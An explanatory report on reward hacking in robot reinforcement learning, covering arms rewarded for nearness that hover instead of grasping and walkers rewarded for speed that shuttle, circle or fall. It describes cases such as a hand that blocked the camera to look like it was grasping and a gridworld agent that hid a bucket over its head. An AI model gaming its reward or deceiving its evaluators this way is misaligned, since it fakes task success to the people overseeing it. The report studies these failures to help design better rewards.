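# Specification gaming and reward hacking in robot reinforcement learning: proximity without contact, velocity without displacement, and oscillation-based progress

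## How robots are trained by reward, and what counts as exploiting it

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A robot, usually simulated at first, tries out movements. A program scores each moment of its behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's controller to increase the total score. The scoring formula is written by a person and may reward something other than the intended task. An arm can then score well by holding its hand beside an object without ever picking it up. A walking robot can score well by thrashing its legs on the spot, falling over early, or pacing back and forth. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Engineers can easily miss it because the score they watch during training looks good throughout.

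### States, episodes and returns

Training proceeds in short time steps. At each step the robot is in some *state*, which can include the angles and speeds of its joints and the position of the object it has to handle. It takes an *action*, such as a command to its motors, then enters a new state and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The robot's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does next. The policy is usually a neural network, and during training it includes some randomness so that the robot tries new actions. An *episode* is a run of steps from a starting position to a stopping point.

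The algorithm is designed to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If the rewards, in order, are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, up to the end of the episode.

Two imaginary robots will serve as examples throughout. One is an arm that must pick up a cube from a table. The other is a legged robot that must walk to a marker on the floor. Both have episodes of 200 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth

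1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁹⁹ = (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = (1 − 0.134) / 0.01 = 86.6.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at the last step of a 200-step episode is worth only 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 0.135, at the start. Small rewards that begin early and continue throughout the episode can therefore add up to more than a large bonus at the end.

An episode can end because the robot reaches a *terminal state*, such as falling over or successfully lifting a cube, or because it reaches a *time limit*. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard open-source toolkit for building training environments, calls these termination and truncation and illustrates them with a car race. If finishing the last lap is a terminal state, the car may cross the line on a course that would crash it a second later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the race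 stops at a time limit instead, training favours driving as though the race will continue, which is slower and safer.

Most algorithms learn from an estimate of the reward still to come. After a terminal state, that estimate is zero. After a time limit, the robot could have carried on, so the algorithm should use its estimate for the last state reached. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and could do so forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, that future reward is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. An algorithm that handles the time limit correctly values step 200 at 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, while one that treats the time limit as a terminal state values it at 1. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) described this confusion as a common mistake, and older software made it easy to make. According to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, the toolkit's predecessor reported both kinds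 of ending with one "done" signal until version 0.26. To compare behaviours, this report uses only the discounted reward that the robot collects within its 200 steps, which is 86.6 in this example.

### Why designers pay for partial achievement

The simplest reward for the arm would be 1 when the cube is up and 0 otherwise. A reward given only for completing the task is called a *sparse reward*. It is hard to exploit because it is close to the task itself. But it is nearly useless to an untrained robot, which has to succeed by chance before it can learn from a success.

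Huber, Helenon and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity under Sparse Interaction and Sparse Reward*, measured how rarely random movements produce a grasp. They ran 400,000 random trajectories in each of ten simulated set-ups, which paired two robot hands with five household objects. Between 9% and 54% of the trajectories touched the object. In the easiest set-up, about 0.06% ended in a grasp. In the hardest, a two-fingered gripper facing a cracker box, the rate was 0.001%, or roughly four grasps in 400,000. The four-fingered hand had an easier task than fully random movement, because it could choose from six ready-made closing movements. Walking poses the same difficulty. A robot that moves its legs at random shuffles around its starting point or falls over, and does not reach a marker several metres away.

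Rewards given only for success are harder to learn from in longer tasks. In *Learning by Playing* (2018), a simulated arm received a reward of 1 only when one block rested on another without touching the robot or the ground. DDPG, a standard algorithm of the time, failed because random exploration was so unlikely to produce a stack that the algorithm never gathered the data it needed. In *Support2Sim* (2026), Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues trained a simulated arm on four pick-and-place tasks with a reward of 1 for success at the final step. After three million steps, the arm had not even learned to reach the object in any of the tasks.

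A *dense reward* gives the robot credit at every step for partial progress. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) describes both a sparse and a dense reward for the same simulated four-legged robot. The sparse reward is 1 once the robot has moved more than 5 units along a line. The dense reward is proportional to displacement along that line, so even a small first movement forward is rewarded. The usual argument for dense rewards, made for example in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), is that without them a learner often fails to find the objective in a practical amount of time.

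Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out, however, in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising machine behaviour, that dense rewards can make an intractable task learnable while replacing the true objective with a stand-in, or *proxy*. In their example, the computer game NetHack, winning is so rare that programs learn nothing from a reward for winning alone, so designers commonly train them on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there repeatedly. For a robot, the proxy is typically a *shaping reward*, an extra term that the designer adds to the task reward to guide learning. These terms can change which behaviour earns the most reward, except in one special family called potential-based shaping.

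### Two terms and their definitions

*Specification gaming* is the broader term. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, use it for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm rewarded for the height of a Lego brick's underside flipped the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the task specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They use "specification" to cover the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the reward formula.

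*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. The paper distinguishes a proxy reward, which the algorithm optimises, from a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return, and the paper shows that this condition is very strict.

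In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found two gaps in earlier definitions of reward hacking. Optimising a reward unrelated to the task also produces bad behaviour, but nobody would call that exploiting the reward. A definition also needs a threshold, because a policy can be mediocre without having exploited anything. They fill both gaps by using an existing policy, the *base policy*, for comparison. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy, and hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy pushes the true reward below what the base policy achieves.

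Under this definition, whether a robot is reward hacking depends on the choice of base policy. An arm that hovers beside the cube does no worse at the task than one that moves at random, which almost never grasps anything. Hovering would therefore not count as reward hacking if the base policy were random, even though it clearly fails when compared with a proper pick-up. A more useful comparison is with a *reference behaviour*, a demonstration or scripted run that does the task as intended. Its counterpart is the *degenerate policy*, a simple policy that leaves the task undone but may still score well, such as hovering, shuttling back and forth or falling over at once.

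Researchers use the terms "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" loosely. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first uses specification gaming as another name for reward hacking, and shortly afterwards as one of six kinds of it. Others say "reward gaming". For robots, it is more useful to define reward hacking narrowly, as specification gaming by a policy trained on a reward.

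All these definitions assume that someone can tell good performance from a high score. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provided an early way to build this distinction into experiments, with a set of small test environments on a grid of cells. Each environment gave the learner a reward and also scored it with a hidden *performance function*, which measured what the experimenters wanted. In one environment, the learner earned reward for every tomato plant that looked watered. It could water the plants, or it could step into a cell with a bucket that went over its head and made every plant look watered. Both algorithms tested learned to use the bucket, so they earned high reward but scored poorly on the performance function because the plants were dry.

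Robot designers can copy the arrangement with a *success measure*, which checks whether the robot did the task but plays no part in the training reward. For the arm, it might check whether the cube is in the gripper and clear of the table when the episode ends. This measure still only approximates what the designer wants. Leike and colleagues note that outside a toy world, the real performance function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer has in mind, and nobody can write it down exactly.

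### A wrong incentive or a failure to learn

Suppose that training ends with the arm hovering next to the cube and a success measure of zero. Two different things may have gone wrong, and a video of the arm will not show which.

The reward function may give a higher score for hovering than for picking up the cube. If hovering scores 86.6 and a scripted pick-up scores 60 under the same formula, the fault is in the reward rather than the algorithm, and more training will only reinforce the hovering. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a reward that seemed sound for years can fail when someone upgrades the algorithm.

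But the scripted pick-up may collect 120. In that case, the reward ranks the two behaviours correctly, but training has not found the better one. The arm has settled in a *local optimum*, a policy that every small change makes worse. Its first clumsy attempts to close the gripper knock the cube away, which reduces the reward for closeness, so training makes the arm less likely to close the gripper again.

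*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a piece of teaching software, contains a case small enough to calculate exactly. A learner crosses a grid towards a goal eight steps away, with a pit only four steps away, and the discount factor is 0.95. Students may edit the rewards. When the pit pays +5, the learner heads for the pit, and this looks like a textbook case of reward hacking. It is not one. A goal reward of 10 and a charge of 0.1 for each earlier step reproduce the published figures:

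- walking to the pit returns 0.95³ × 5 − 0.29 = 4.0
- walking to the goal returns 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.60 = 6.38

The goal is still the better choice under the edited reward, but the learner converged too early on the nearer pit. The pit becomes the best destination only when its reward exceeds 7.774, the *break-even point* at which the degenerate policy and the reference behaviour earn the same return. The learner enters the pit in both cases, but the students have an exploration problem below that value and a reward problem above it.

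On a grid, a computer can calculate the optimal policy and compare it with the learned one. This isn't possible for a robot with a dozen joints, so the practical substitute is to run the reference behaviour and compare its return with that of the learned policy. If the reference behaviour earns more, the learned policy is not optimal, and training has failed to find a better one. If it earns less, the reward favours the wrong behaviour. The comparison covers only the behaviours tested, so even if picking up an object earns more than hovering near it, an untested behaviour may earn more than both.

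The dense-reward runs of Chopra and colleagues look like a failure to learn. Their reward rose in stages: up to 1.2 for approaching the object, about 1.8 to 3.85 for lining up the hand, 4 to 5 for a grasp, then more for lifting, transport and release, up to 10 for success. With this reward the arm learned to reach the object in all four tasks, whereas with the sparse reward it had learned nothing. In three of the four it then stopped short of grasping, although the next stage had a higher reward. In the fourth it lifted a banana in 119 of 128 trials but never placed it. A quarter of the training episodes began with the object already in the gripper, so ignorance of the later stages doesn't fully explain these results. The stage scores leave out penalties for disturbing other objects and for abrupt movements, which might reduce the advantage of continuing, so a failure to learn is the likely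 explanation but not a certain one. Three million steps is also a modest amount of training, and a longer run might have got further.

If the reward creates the wrong incentive, the designer needs to change it, but if the robot has failed to learn, it needs help with exploration, such as more training, practice on simpler subtasks, or demonstrations. Chopra and colleagues trained a policy to imitate 3,000 scripted runs per task, and it averaged 91% success on the same four tasks. Some of the runs included deliberate noise so that the policy also learned to recover from errors. The policy used a different control scheme and training budget, so this is not a clean comparison with reinforcement learning. A designer who mistakes a failure to learn for a weak incentive, and raises the bonus for closeness, may create a wrong incentive.

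### Simulator errors and narrow training

Two other problems can look similar on video. One is an error in the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They count this as specification gaming because the designer's assumptions about the physics were part of the task. Dharna and colleagues distinguish it from exploiting the reward because the designer usually fixes the bug or adds the missing constraint to the environment, and can leave the reward unchanged. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and environment define the task together. A rough check is whether the behaviour would earn the same reward on real hardware. Hovering without contact would, but sliding on hooked legs probably would not.

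The other is training with a correct reward in too few situations. An arm that has only ever seen the cube in one spot may keep reaching for that spot after the cube has moved, and end up hovering over bare table. Leike and colleagues tested this with a grid on which the learner had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The reward and the hidden performance function were identical. They trained two algorithms on one layout, then moved the edge of the lava by one cell. Reaching the goal was worth 50, less 1 for each step taken, but the average returns on the new layout were −72.5 and −78.5. In some runs the learner went straight into the lava, and in others it bumped against the same wall for the whole episode. The natural remedy is more varied training, in which a policy that copes with more layouts also collects more reward. When the reward is faulty, as Leike and colleagues observe,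 the learner has no incentive to correct it.

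## Reward for being near an object without touching it

An arm must reach an object before it can pick it up, so dense rewards for grasping usually begin with a payment for closeness. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for a robot simulator, uses a common formula:

reward per step = 1 − tanh(10d)

Here d is the distance in metres from the gripper to the object. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the reward is 1 at zero distance and falls toward 0 as the gripper moves away. It is 0.803 at 2 cm, 0.538 at 5 cm, 0.238 at 10 cm and 0.005 at 30 cm. MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube*, which documents a training task for a simulated arm, has the same curve multiplied by 1.5. *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, from the ManiSkill toolkit, has a gentler curve, with 5 in place of 10.

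This reward suits tasks that only require getting close to something. NVIDIA's *Custom Reward Functions*, another tutorial, applies it to an arm that has to bring its hand to a given point. The reward causes problems when getting close is only the first step. It depends on the gripper's current position rather than on the arm's progress, so an arm that stops beside the cube receives the same reward at every step until the episode ends.

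A steeper curve reduces the reward for hovering but gives less guidance from far away. With a coefficient of 50 instead of 10, the reward for hovering at 2 cm is only 0.238. At 10 cm, however, the reward is already below 0.0001, so it barely indicates whether an arm starting there is moving in the right direction.

### When hovering pays better than grasping

The example arm has 200 steps per episode and a discount factor of 0.99. If it starts beside a cube 3 cm wide, d is the distance from a point between its fingertips to the centre of the cube. When d is 2 cm, that point is just outside the cube. Hovering there for the whole episode earns 0.803 per step, for a discounted return of 0.803 × 86.6 = 69.5.

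If the arm tries to grasp the cube and succeeds, the cube sits between the fingertips, d is zero, and the arm earns 1 per step, or 86.6 in total. If it fails, it knocks the cube off the table and earns nothing more. An attempt that succeeds with probability p therefore earns 86.6p on average, which exceeds the 69.5 from hovering only when p is above 0.803. Hovering is the better policy whenever more than about 20% of attempts fail, and an untrained arm fails almost every time.

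The same comparison works for other rewards. If hovering pays h per step, a successful grasp pays s and a failed one pays f, the break-even success rate is

p = (h − f) / (s − f).

The length of the episode and the discount factor cancel out, so giving the arm more time does not make grasping more attractive. Other terms in the reward do move the break-even point:

| Change to the example | Success rate at which grasping breaks even |
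|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Holding the cube costs 0.05 per step in extra motor effort | 84% |
| The gripper must first back off to 10 cm for 10 steps to open | 87% |
| Contact with the cube costs 0.1 per step | 89% |
| Contact costs 0.1 and effort 0.05 | 94% |
| Contact costs 0.2 | Never: holding pays 0.8, hovering 0.803 |

The grasp reward in BEHAVIOR, a Stanford simulation project, combines rewards for closeness and grasping with penalties for collisions, large actions and excessive hand movement. Designers add such penalties for good reasons, but an arm that moves and touches things incurs them more often than one that hovers, so the reward for grasping has to be large enough to outweigh them.

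The example assumes that a failed attempt loses the cube for good. If the cube instead rolls only a little way, and the arm is hovering over it again 10 steps later, a failure loses 7.7 in reward and a success gains 17.1, so grasping breaks even at a success rate of 31%. A raised rim around the table could therefore remove much of the incentive to hover without any change to the reward formula.

The example also understates the problem. An arm can lower its open fingers around the cube without touching it, which brings the distance d to zero and earns the full reward of 1 per step. If the reaching term is the only reward, closing the gripper then adds nothing, and any risk of failure lowers the expected reward.

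### The flipped brick and the hand that appeared to grasp

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another in episodes of 150 steps (7.5 seconds). Their published reward was 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, reasoning that the arm could only get it that high by holding it.

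While designing this reward, Popov and colleagues calculated its grasping component from the wrong reference point, the underside of the brick, so the arm in Krakovna and colleagues' example could earn that component by flipping the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller specification would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. They add that designers can easily miss one of these conditions.

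Popov and colleagues list two other failures from the same stage of design. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held on to the brick because letting go would stop the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. They describe all three cases in one sentence and show them in a video, which is good evidence that the failures happen, but they don't report how often each occurred or how much reward it produced.

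The second well-known case used a reward learned from people's judgements instead of a distance formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The researchers trained a neural network to assign rewards that would predict these choices, then trained the robot to maximise those rewards. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that a robot hand meant to grasp an object instead placed itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. This case is often credited to the paper but does not appear in it.

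In the model that Christiano and colleagues used, the probability that a person prefers one of two clips depends on the difference between their total rewards. If people choose a fake grasp as often as a real one, the best-fitting rewards for the two are equal, and the fake one is easier to perform. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The lines corrected the judges' view of this scene, but another camera angle or a partly hidden object could cause the same error. The announcement gives no figures for how well the hand grasped afterwards.

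### Recent cases

Well-documented recent cases of a gripper that hovers are hard to find. The arm that Chopra and colleagues trained in 2026 often stopped short of grasping, but this was probably due more to a failure to learn than to the reward. *Critic Architecture Matters* (Yardımcı, 2026) describes a related problem with a simulated humanoid robot that had to bring its hand to a series of target points, with a new target appearing automatically after each one. Yardımcı observed that rewarding closeness under this arrangement could let a policy accumulate credit for reaches it had not really made. For example, if a new target appears beside the hand, the robot can score without moving.

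Yardımcı then trained a version with five countermeasures. One counted a reach only if the hand was close to the target, had moved a minimum distance and had arrived in time. Another penalized keeping still. In a standing test, this version made valid reaches to 60.9% of targets, compared with 65.2% for a version without the countermeasures. In a walking test, the figures were 56.2% and 63.1%. The countermeasures also did not reduce the share of standing reaches that failed the minimum-distance rule (11 percentage points with them and 7.5 without), although some of these may have been genuine short reaches.

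This is weak evidence against the countermeasures because Yardımcı trained each version only once, and the two versions also differed in their training schedule, number of parallel simulations and starting policy. Still, the result shows that a designer cannot assume sensible precautions will improve task performance.

A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *RL Lift env can't train successfully*, describes behavior closer to hovering but in much less detail. A user replaced the robot in a lifting task and found that the new one "could only go close but not pick up". The original robot had learned the task, which suggests that the reward could work. But the user had also changed where the object appeared and removed a reward term, so the cause could be the reward, the new gripper or the training.

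### Paying more for each later stage

The most common fix is a *staged reward*, in which each later stage of the task gives more reward than all the earlier ones. By the formula above, if a failed attempt gets no reward, the break-even success rate is the hovering reward divided by the grasping reward, so doubling the grasping reward halves the success rate the arm needs.

robosuite, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, pays up to 1 for reaching a cube, 0.25 more for grasping it and 1 more for lifting it. ManiSkill's cube-picking task adds 1 for a grasp, then up to 1 for bringing the held cube to its goal, and pays 5 per step once the cube is there and the arm is still. Its stacking task, in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, pays up to 2 for reaching, 4 to 5 for holding the cube, 6 to 7 once the cube is on top of the other, and 8 for success.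 MotrixLab pays 30 for a lifted cube. The table compares these rewards on the harsh assumption that a failed attempt pays nothing afterwards. It leaves out penalties and payments for moving the cube to a goal. The robosuite documentation gives only the range of its reaching term, so the table assumes the curve 1 − tanh(10d).

| Task | Hovering at 2 cm, per step | After a successful attempt, per step | Hovering pays better if failures exceed |
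|---|---|---|---|
| Example arm, reaching term only | 0.80 | 1.00 | 20% |
| robosuite, cube gripped but not lifted | 0.80 | 1.25 | 36% |
| robosuite, cube lifted | 0.80 | 2.25 | 64% |
| ManiSkill, cube picked up | 0.90 | 2.00 | 55% |
| ManiSkill, cube held for stacking | 1.80 | 4.00 | 55% |
| MotrixLab, cube lifted | 1.20 | 31.50 | 96% |

Even the better rewards favour hovering early in training, because the policy may then fail far more than 64% of the time. Hovering can also look like success on a graph of training reward. In the robosuite lifting task, an arm that hovers 2 cm from the object collects 36% of the maximum reward at every step without lifting anything.

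Very large rewards for later stages create a different risk. With MotrixLab's weights, the arm earns about 25 times as much for a lifted cube as for hovering. That gives it a strong incentive to trigger the lifting reward, whether by grasping the cube or by some other means.

Staged rewards can also make an arm stop at a later step of the task. In robosuite's pick-and-place task, an arm earns at most 0.1 for reaching an object, up to 0.7 for holding it above the correct bin, and 1 for placing it in the bin. If a dropped object lands out of reach, an arm that misses the bin more than 30% of the time earns more by holding on to the object.

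A staged reward can also fail at the transition between stages. Popov and colleagues' arm kept hold of its brick because letting go reduced its reward. ManiSkill's stacking reward avoids this problem because, once one cube is on the other, it no longer depends on keeping a grip and rises as the fingers open. The arm earns the final reward of 8 only after it has let go and the cube is still.

A staged reward can fail to teach a task even when later stages earn more. Popov and colleagues gave a robot arm fixed rewards for reaching, grasping and stacking. The arm learned to grasp but not to stack, even though stacking earned four times as much as grasping. It learned the whole task only after they added rewards that rose smoothly as the brick approached its destination. In another experiment, they kept the fixed rewards for grasping and stacking but began some episodes with the brick already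 in the gripper, and some of the arms learned to stack. Since the reward had not changed, the earlier failure was probably due to insufficient exploration.

### Requiring contact or a grip

A *gate* is a condition that must hold before another reward term is given. The simplest gate for the arm is contact, so that the lifting reward counts only while the gripper is touching the cube. This rules out hovering alone, but a light tap satisfies the condition. If each new touch earns a bonus, the arm can collect reward repeatedly by tapping. If the sensor registers any contact, touching the cube with the back of the hand or the forearm also satisfies the gate, much as a humanoid in a later example pushed a box with its torso.

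Some reward gates use distance instead of contact. MotrixLab gives its lifting reward when the cube is more than 4 cm high and within 5 cm of the hand. An arm could meet both conditions by scooping the cube up on the outside of its fingers. It might also flick the cube into the air and follow it with the hand, although this would meet the conditions only briefly.

A stricter gate requires both fingers to press on the object, towards each other. This rules out taps and contact with the forearm, but the arm can still squeeze the object without lifting it. In ManiSkill's picking task, squeezing a cube on the table earns at least 2 of the maximum 5 reward per step. A firm grip can also be wrong for the task. Popov and colleagues found that their arm held the brick in a way that prevented stacking. On real hardware the check may be cruder. According to a comment in ManiSkill's code, some people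 infer a grasp when the gripper can't close fully, so any object between the fingers would pass.

Gates can also hide mistakes elsewhere in the reward. In the task defined in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.two_robot_pick_cube*, one arm pushes a cube across the table and a second arm takes it to a goal. The code labels one quantity as the distance from the object to the goal, but calculates the distance from the second arm's gripper to the goal. The error does little harm because this reward term applies only while that arm is gripping the cube, when the two distances are nearly the same. Without the gate, the arm could earn this reward by moving its empty gripper to the goal.

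The success measure needs the same scrutiny as the reward. ManiSkill describes its picking task as grasping a cube and moving it to a goal, but the success check requires only that the cube is within 2.5 cm of the goal and the robot is not moving. Goals lie anywhere from the cube's resting height to 30 cm above it, so in up to about 8% of episodes the arm can succeed by pushing the cube along the table. A designer who wants to know whether the arm can grasp should record grasps separately.

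Another option is to change the training set-up so that poor grips are harder to learn. In *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), researchers turned a simulated robot hand palm upwards and dropped objects into it. They argue that catching encourages the fingers to wrap around an object, and so suppresses unnatural grips that exploit the reward. The set-up also removes most of the hand's movement towards the object, and with it the opportunity to hover nearby. An arm would need separate training to pick an object up from a table.

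### Paying for height, progress or a limited time

Rewarding the cube's height gives nothing extra to an arm that only hovers, because the cube stays on the table. The SAPIEN tutorial includes such a reward, but it counts any height the cube gains, whether or not the arm is holding it. The cube is 4 cm wide, so its centre rests 2 cm above the table. If the arm wedges a finger under one side and balances the cube on an edge, the centre rises to 2.83 cm. The height term divides the 0.83 cm gain by 2 cm, so the arm earns 0.41 per step for the tilted cube, on top of the reward for closeness.

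Tilting the cube does not pass the tutorial's success check, which requires the cube's centre to rise above 4 cm. Even when the cube is balanced on a corner, its centre reaches only 3.46 cm. The arm can still receive reward while the cube stays tilted, and because success ends the episode, it may get more reward by never finishing the lift. Rewarding height only while the arm grips the cube prevents this, but the reward then depends on how accurately the grip is detected.

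Rewarding the change in distance addresses hovering more directly. Each step's reward is the change in 1 − tanh(10d) since the previous step. Moving from 30 cm to 2 cm then yields about 0.80 in total, ignoring discounting, and staying there adds nothing. If a separate term gives 1 per step for holding the cube, and a failed attempt loses the 0.80 gained on the way in, grasping breaks even at a success rate of about 1%, compared with 80% before.

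*Grasp-Oriented Non-Prehensile Manipulation via Learning a Graspability Field* (2026) uses this approach for an arm that pushes objects into positions where they are easier to grasp. Its reaching reward is a form of potential-based shaping, calculated from the distance between hand and object. A version that rewards approaching without penalizing retreating would let the arm collect reward for the same progress repeatedly. The shaping reward is also much smaller than the 69.5 available for hovering, so a designer who switches to it may have to reduce penalties for effort and contact that were previously too small to matter.

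The designer can also stop the reaching reward after a fixed time. *PiHand* (2026), a paper on training simulated hands, did this for two comparison methods. For the first 40 frames, it rewarded only the approach to a suitable grasping pose, then switched to rewarding movement of the object along its intended path. If the example arm received its reaching term for only 40 steps, hovering would return 26.6 instead of 69.5. But because the cutoff is fixed, an arm that arrives late, or drops the object and has to approach it again, gets no further guidance from the reaching term.

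Finally, a designer can keep closeness out of the main reward. *Learning by Playing* treated touching an object, moving it and bringing it near another object as separate practice tasks, each with its own reward and policy. The robot switched between tasks during an episode, and the policy for the main task learned from all of the robot's experience. Hovering could therefore earn reward only in a practice task. A real arm trained this way learned to lift a block in about 10 hours and succeeded in all of roughly 50 test trials. However, this method makes training longer and more complicated. In simulation, the version that chose practice tasks at random needed about 5,000 episodes on each of 36 parallel simulated arms to stack two blocks well.

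## Reward for speed without getting anywhere

Tasks that require a robot to travel usually reward it for how fast it moves, whereas a hovering arm is rewarded for where its hand is. Speed is a convenient dense reward, but a policy can often produce it without getting the robot anywhere.

One velocity reward does guarantee travel. Fix a direction on the floor, call it x, and at every step pay the robot its velocity along x multiplied by the length of the step, Δt. That product is the distance the robot moved along x, negative if it moved backwards, so over an episode

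v₀Δt + v₁Δt + v₂Δt + … = x(end) − x(start).

The total reward equals the displacement. Each metre back cancels a metre forward, and a robot that paces up and down earns nothing overall.

Discounting changes this only slightly. Suppose the example robot's 200 steps last 10 seconds and the discount factor is 0.99. Walking straight ahead at 1 m/s returns 4.33. Repeatedly walking 1 m forward and 1 m back at the same speed returns 0.43, about a tenth as much. This return is above zero because each backward leg comes later than the forward leg before it and is discounted more. The other sums in this section ignore discounting.

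### Small changes that break the identity

Walking straight ahead at 1 m/s for 10 seconds earns 10 under every reward in this table. The behaviours listed produce little or no displacement.

| What the reward pays for | Behaviour | Reward in 10 s | Distance from start at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed velocity along a fixed direction | Shuttling at 1 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| Speed without a sign | Shuttling at 1 m/s | 10 | 0 |
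| Forward velocity in the robot's own frame | Driving round a circle of 0.5 m radius at 1 m/s | 10 | 0.54 m |
| Speed of the wheel rims | Spinning the wheels against a wall | 10 | 0 |
| Velocity, with negative values set to zero | Shuttling at 1 m/s | 5 | 0 |
| Velocity, with negative values set to zero | 1 m/s forward, 2 m/s back | 6.7 | 0 |

In the third row, "forward" means the direction the robot is facing, which changes as the robot turns. The robot completes a lap every 3.1 seconds and never leaves a patch 1 m wide, yet its forward velocity is always 1 m/s.

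The wheel reward fails because summing a velocity gives the displacement only of the thing being measured. For a wheel, that is the distance its rim has turned, which equals the distance the robot has travelled only if the wheel doesn't slip. A leg joint has a limited range, so its signed velocity can never add up to much. A designer who wants the legs to move a lot may therefore reward joint speed regardless of direction, but a robot thrashing on its back can earn that reward as easily as one that runs.

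Setting negative velocities to zero lets the robot move back without losing reward, and the faster it returns, the more reward it can collect in the same time. One-sided progress rewards have the same flaw. A cap on high speeds is harmless by comparison because it can only make the total reward smaller than the displacement.

Rewarding the highest speed in an episode works even less well. One lunge at 2 m/s followed by nine seconds on the floor gets twice the reward of ten seconds of walking at 1 m/s. Averages over a group can also be misleading; for example, some simulated cars raised their mean velocity by not merging.

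### The falling creatures and the Mindstorms robot

The best-known case of unwanted speed comes from simulated evolution, in which a program copies and varies the highest-scoring designs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of accounts from researchers in that field, includes one about Karl Sims, who in 1994 jointly evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures made of connected blocks. Sims scored the creatures on their average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving for longer. On his page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims points to a film of outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating".

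When a rigid pole of height h topples about its foot, its centre of mass moves h/2 sideways. Over ten seconds, that gives an average of 0.1 m/s for a 2 m pole and 0.5 m/s for a 10 m pole, so growing taller raises the score without any control. But the displacement is real, so a reward for signed velocity would also have counted it. The loophole came from the energy stored in the starting pose and a test so short that a single fall could produce a high average speed. Over a minute, the 2 m pole would average less than 0.02 m/s.

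Lehman and colleagues report that the fix was to begin each simulation with a period in which the creature's stored energy could run out, and to count movement only after that. Sims scored swimming creatures by their greatest distance from the start, which favours a straight path over a circle, and gave extra weight to speed late in the test, which favours steady swimming over one initial push. An ordinary robot can't evolve a taller body, but if it starts an episode upright, it can still gain speed by throwing itself forward.

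Lehman and colleagues also describe how another researcher, Krcah, bred creatures to jump. Krcah first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of mass, and some scored well by being motionless towers. Krcah then switched to the height of the block that had started lowest. This closed the first loophole, but the new winners exploited another. They were poles with a heavy head that kicked off and toppled, swinging the foot high into the air, and some scored nearly ten times better than before.

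Shuttling has also been reported on a physical robot. Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, on board a Lego robot and got differing results on two tasks. Later accounts describe a robot that was meant to follow a path but went back and forth on a straight stretch of it. A reward for staying on the path while moving would explain this, because the reward is the same in both directions and a straight stretch is easier to follow than a bend. The case shows that shuttling does not depend on a simulator error, but the evidence is anecdotal, without figures for how often the robot did it or how much reward it received.

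### Paying a robot to match a commanded velocity

Designers of legged robots now mostly reward something else. They give the robot a target velocity, which may change from one episode to the next, and pay it for matching the target. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published a widely copied version with their open-source code, legged_gym. They simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once and trained them to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. With v for the robot's horizontal velocity and v* for the command, the main reward is

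exp(−(v − v*)² / 0.25).

The term equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. A similar term with half the weight rewards matching a commanded turning rate. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) still uses this form, with weights of 1.2 and 1.1. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), which deliberately uses few reward terms, calls velocity tracking the main driver of walking.

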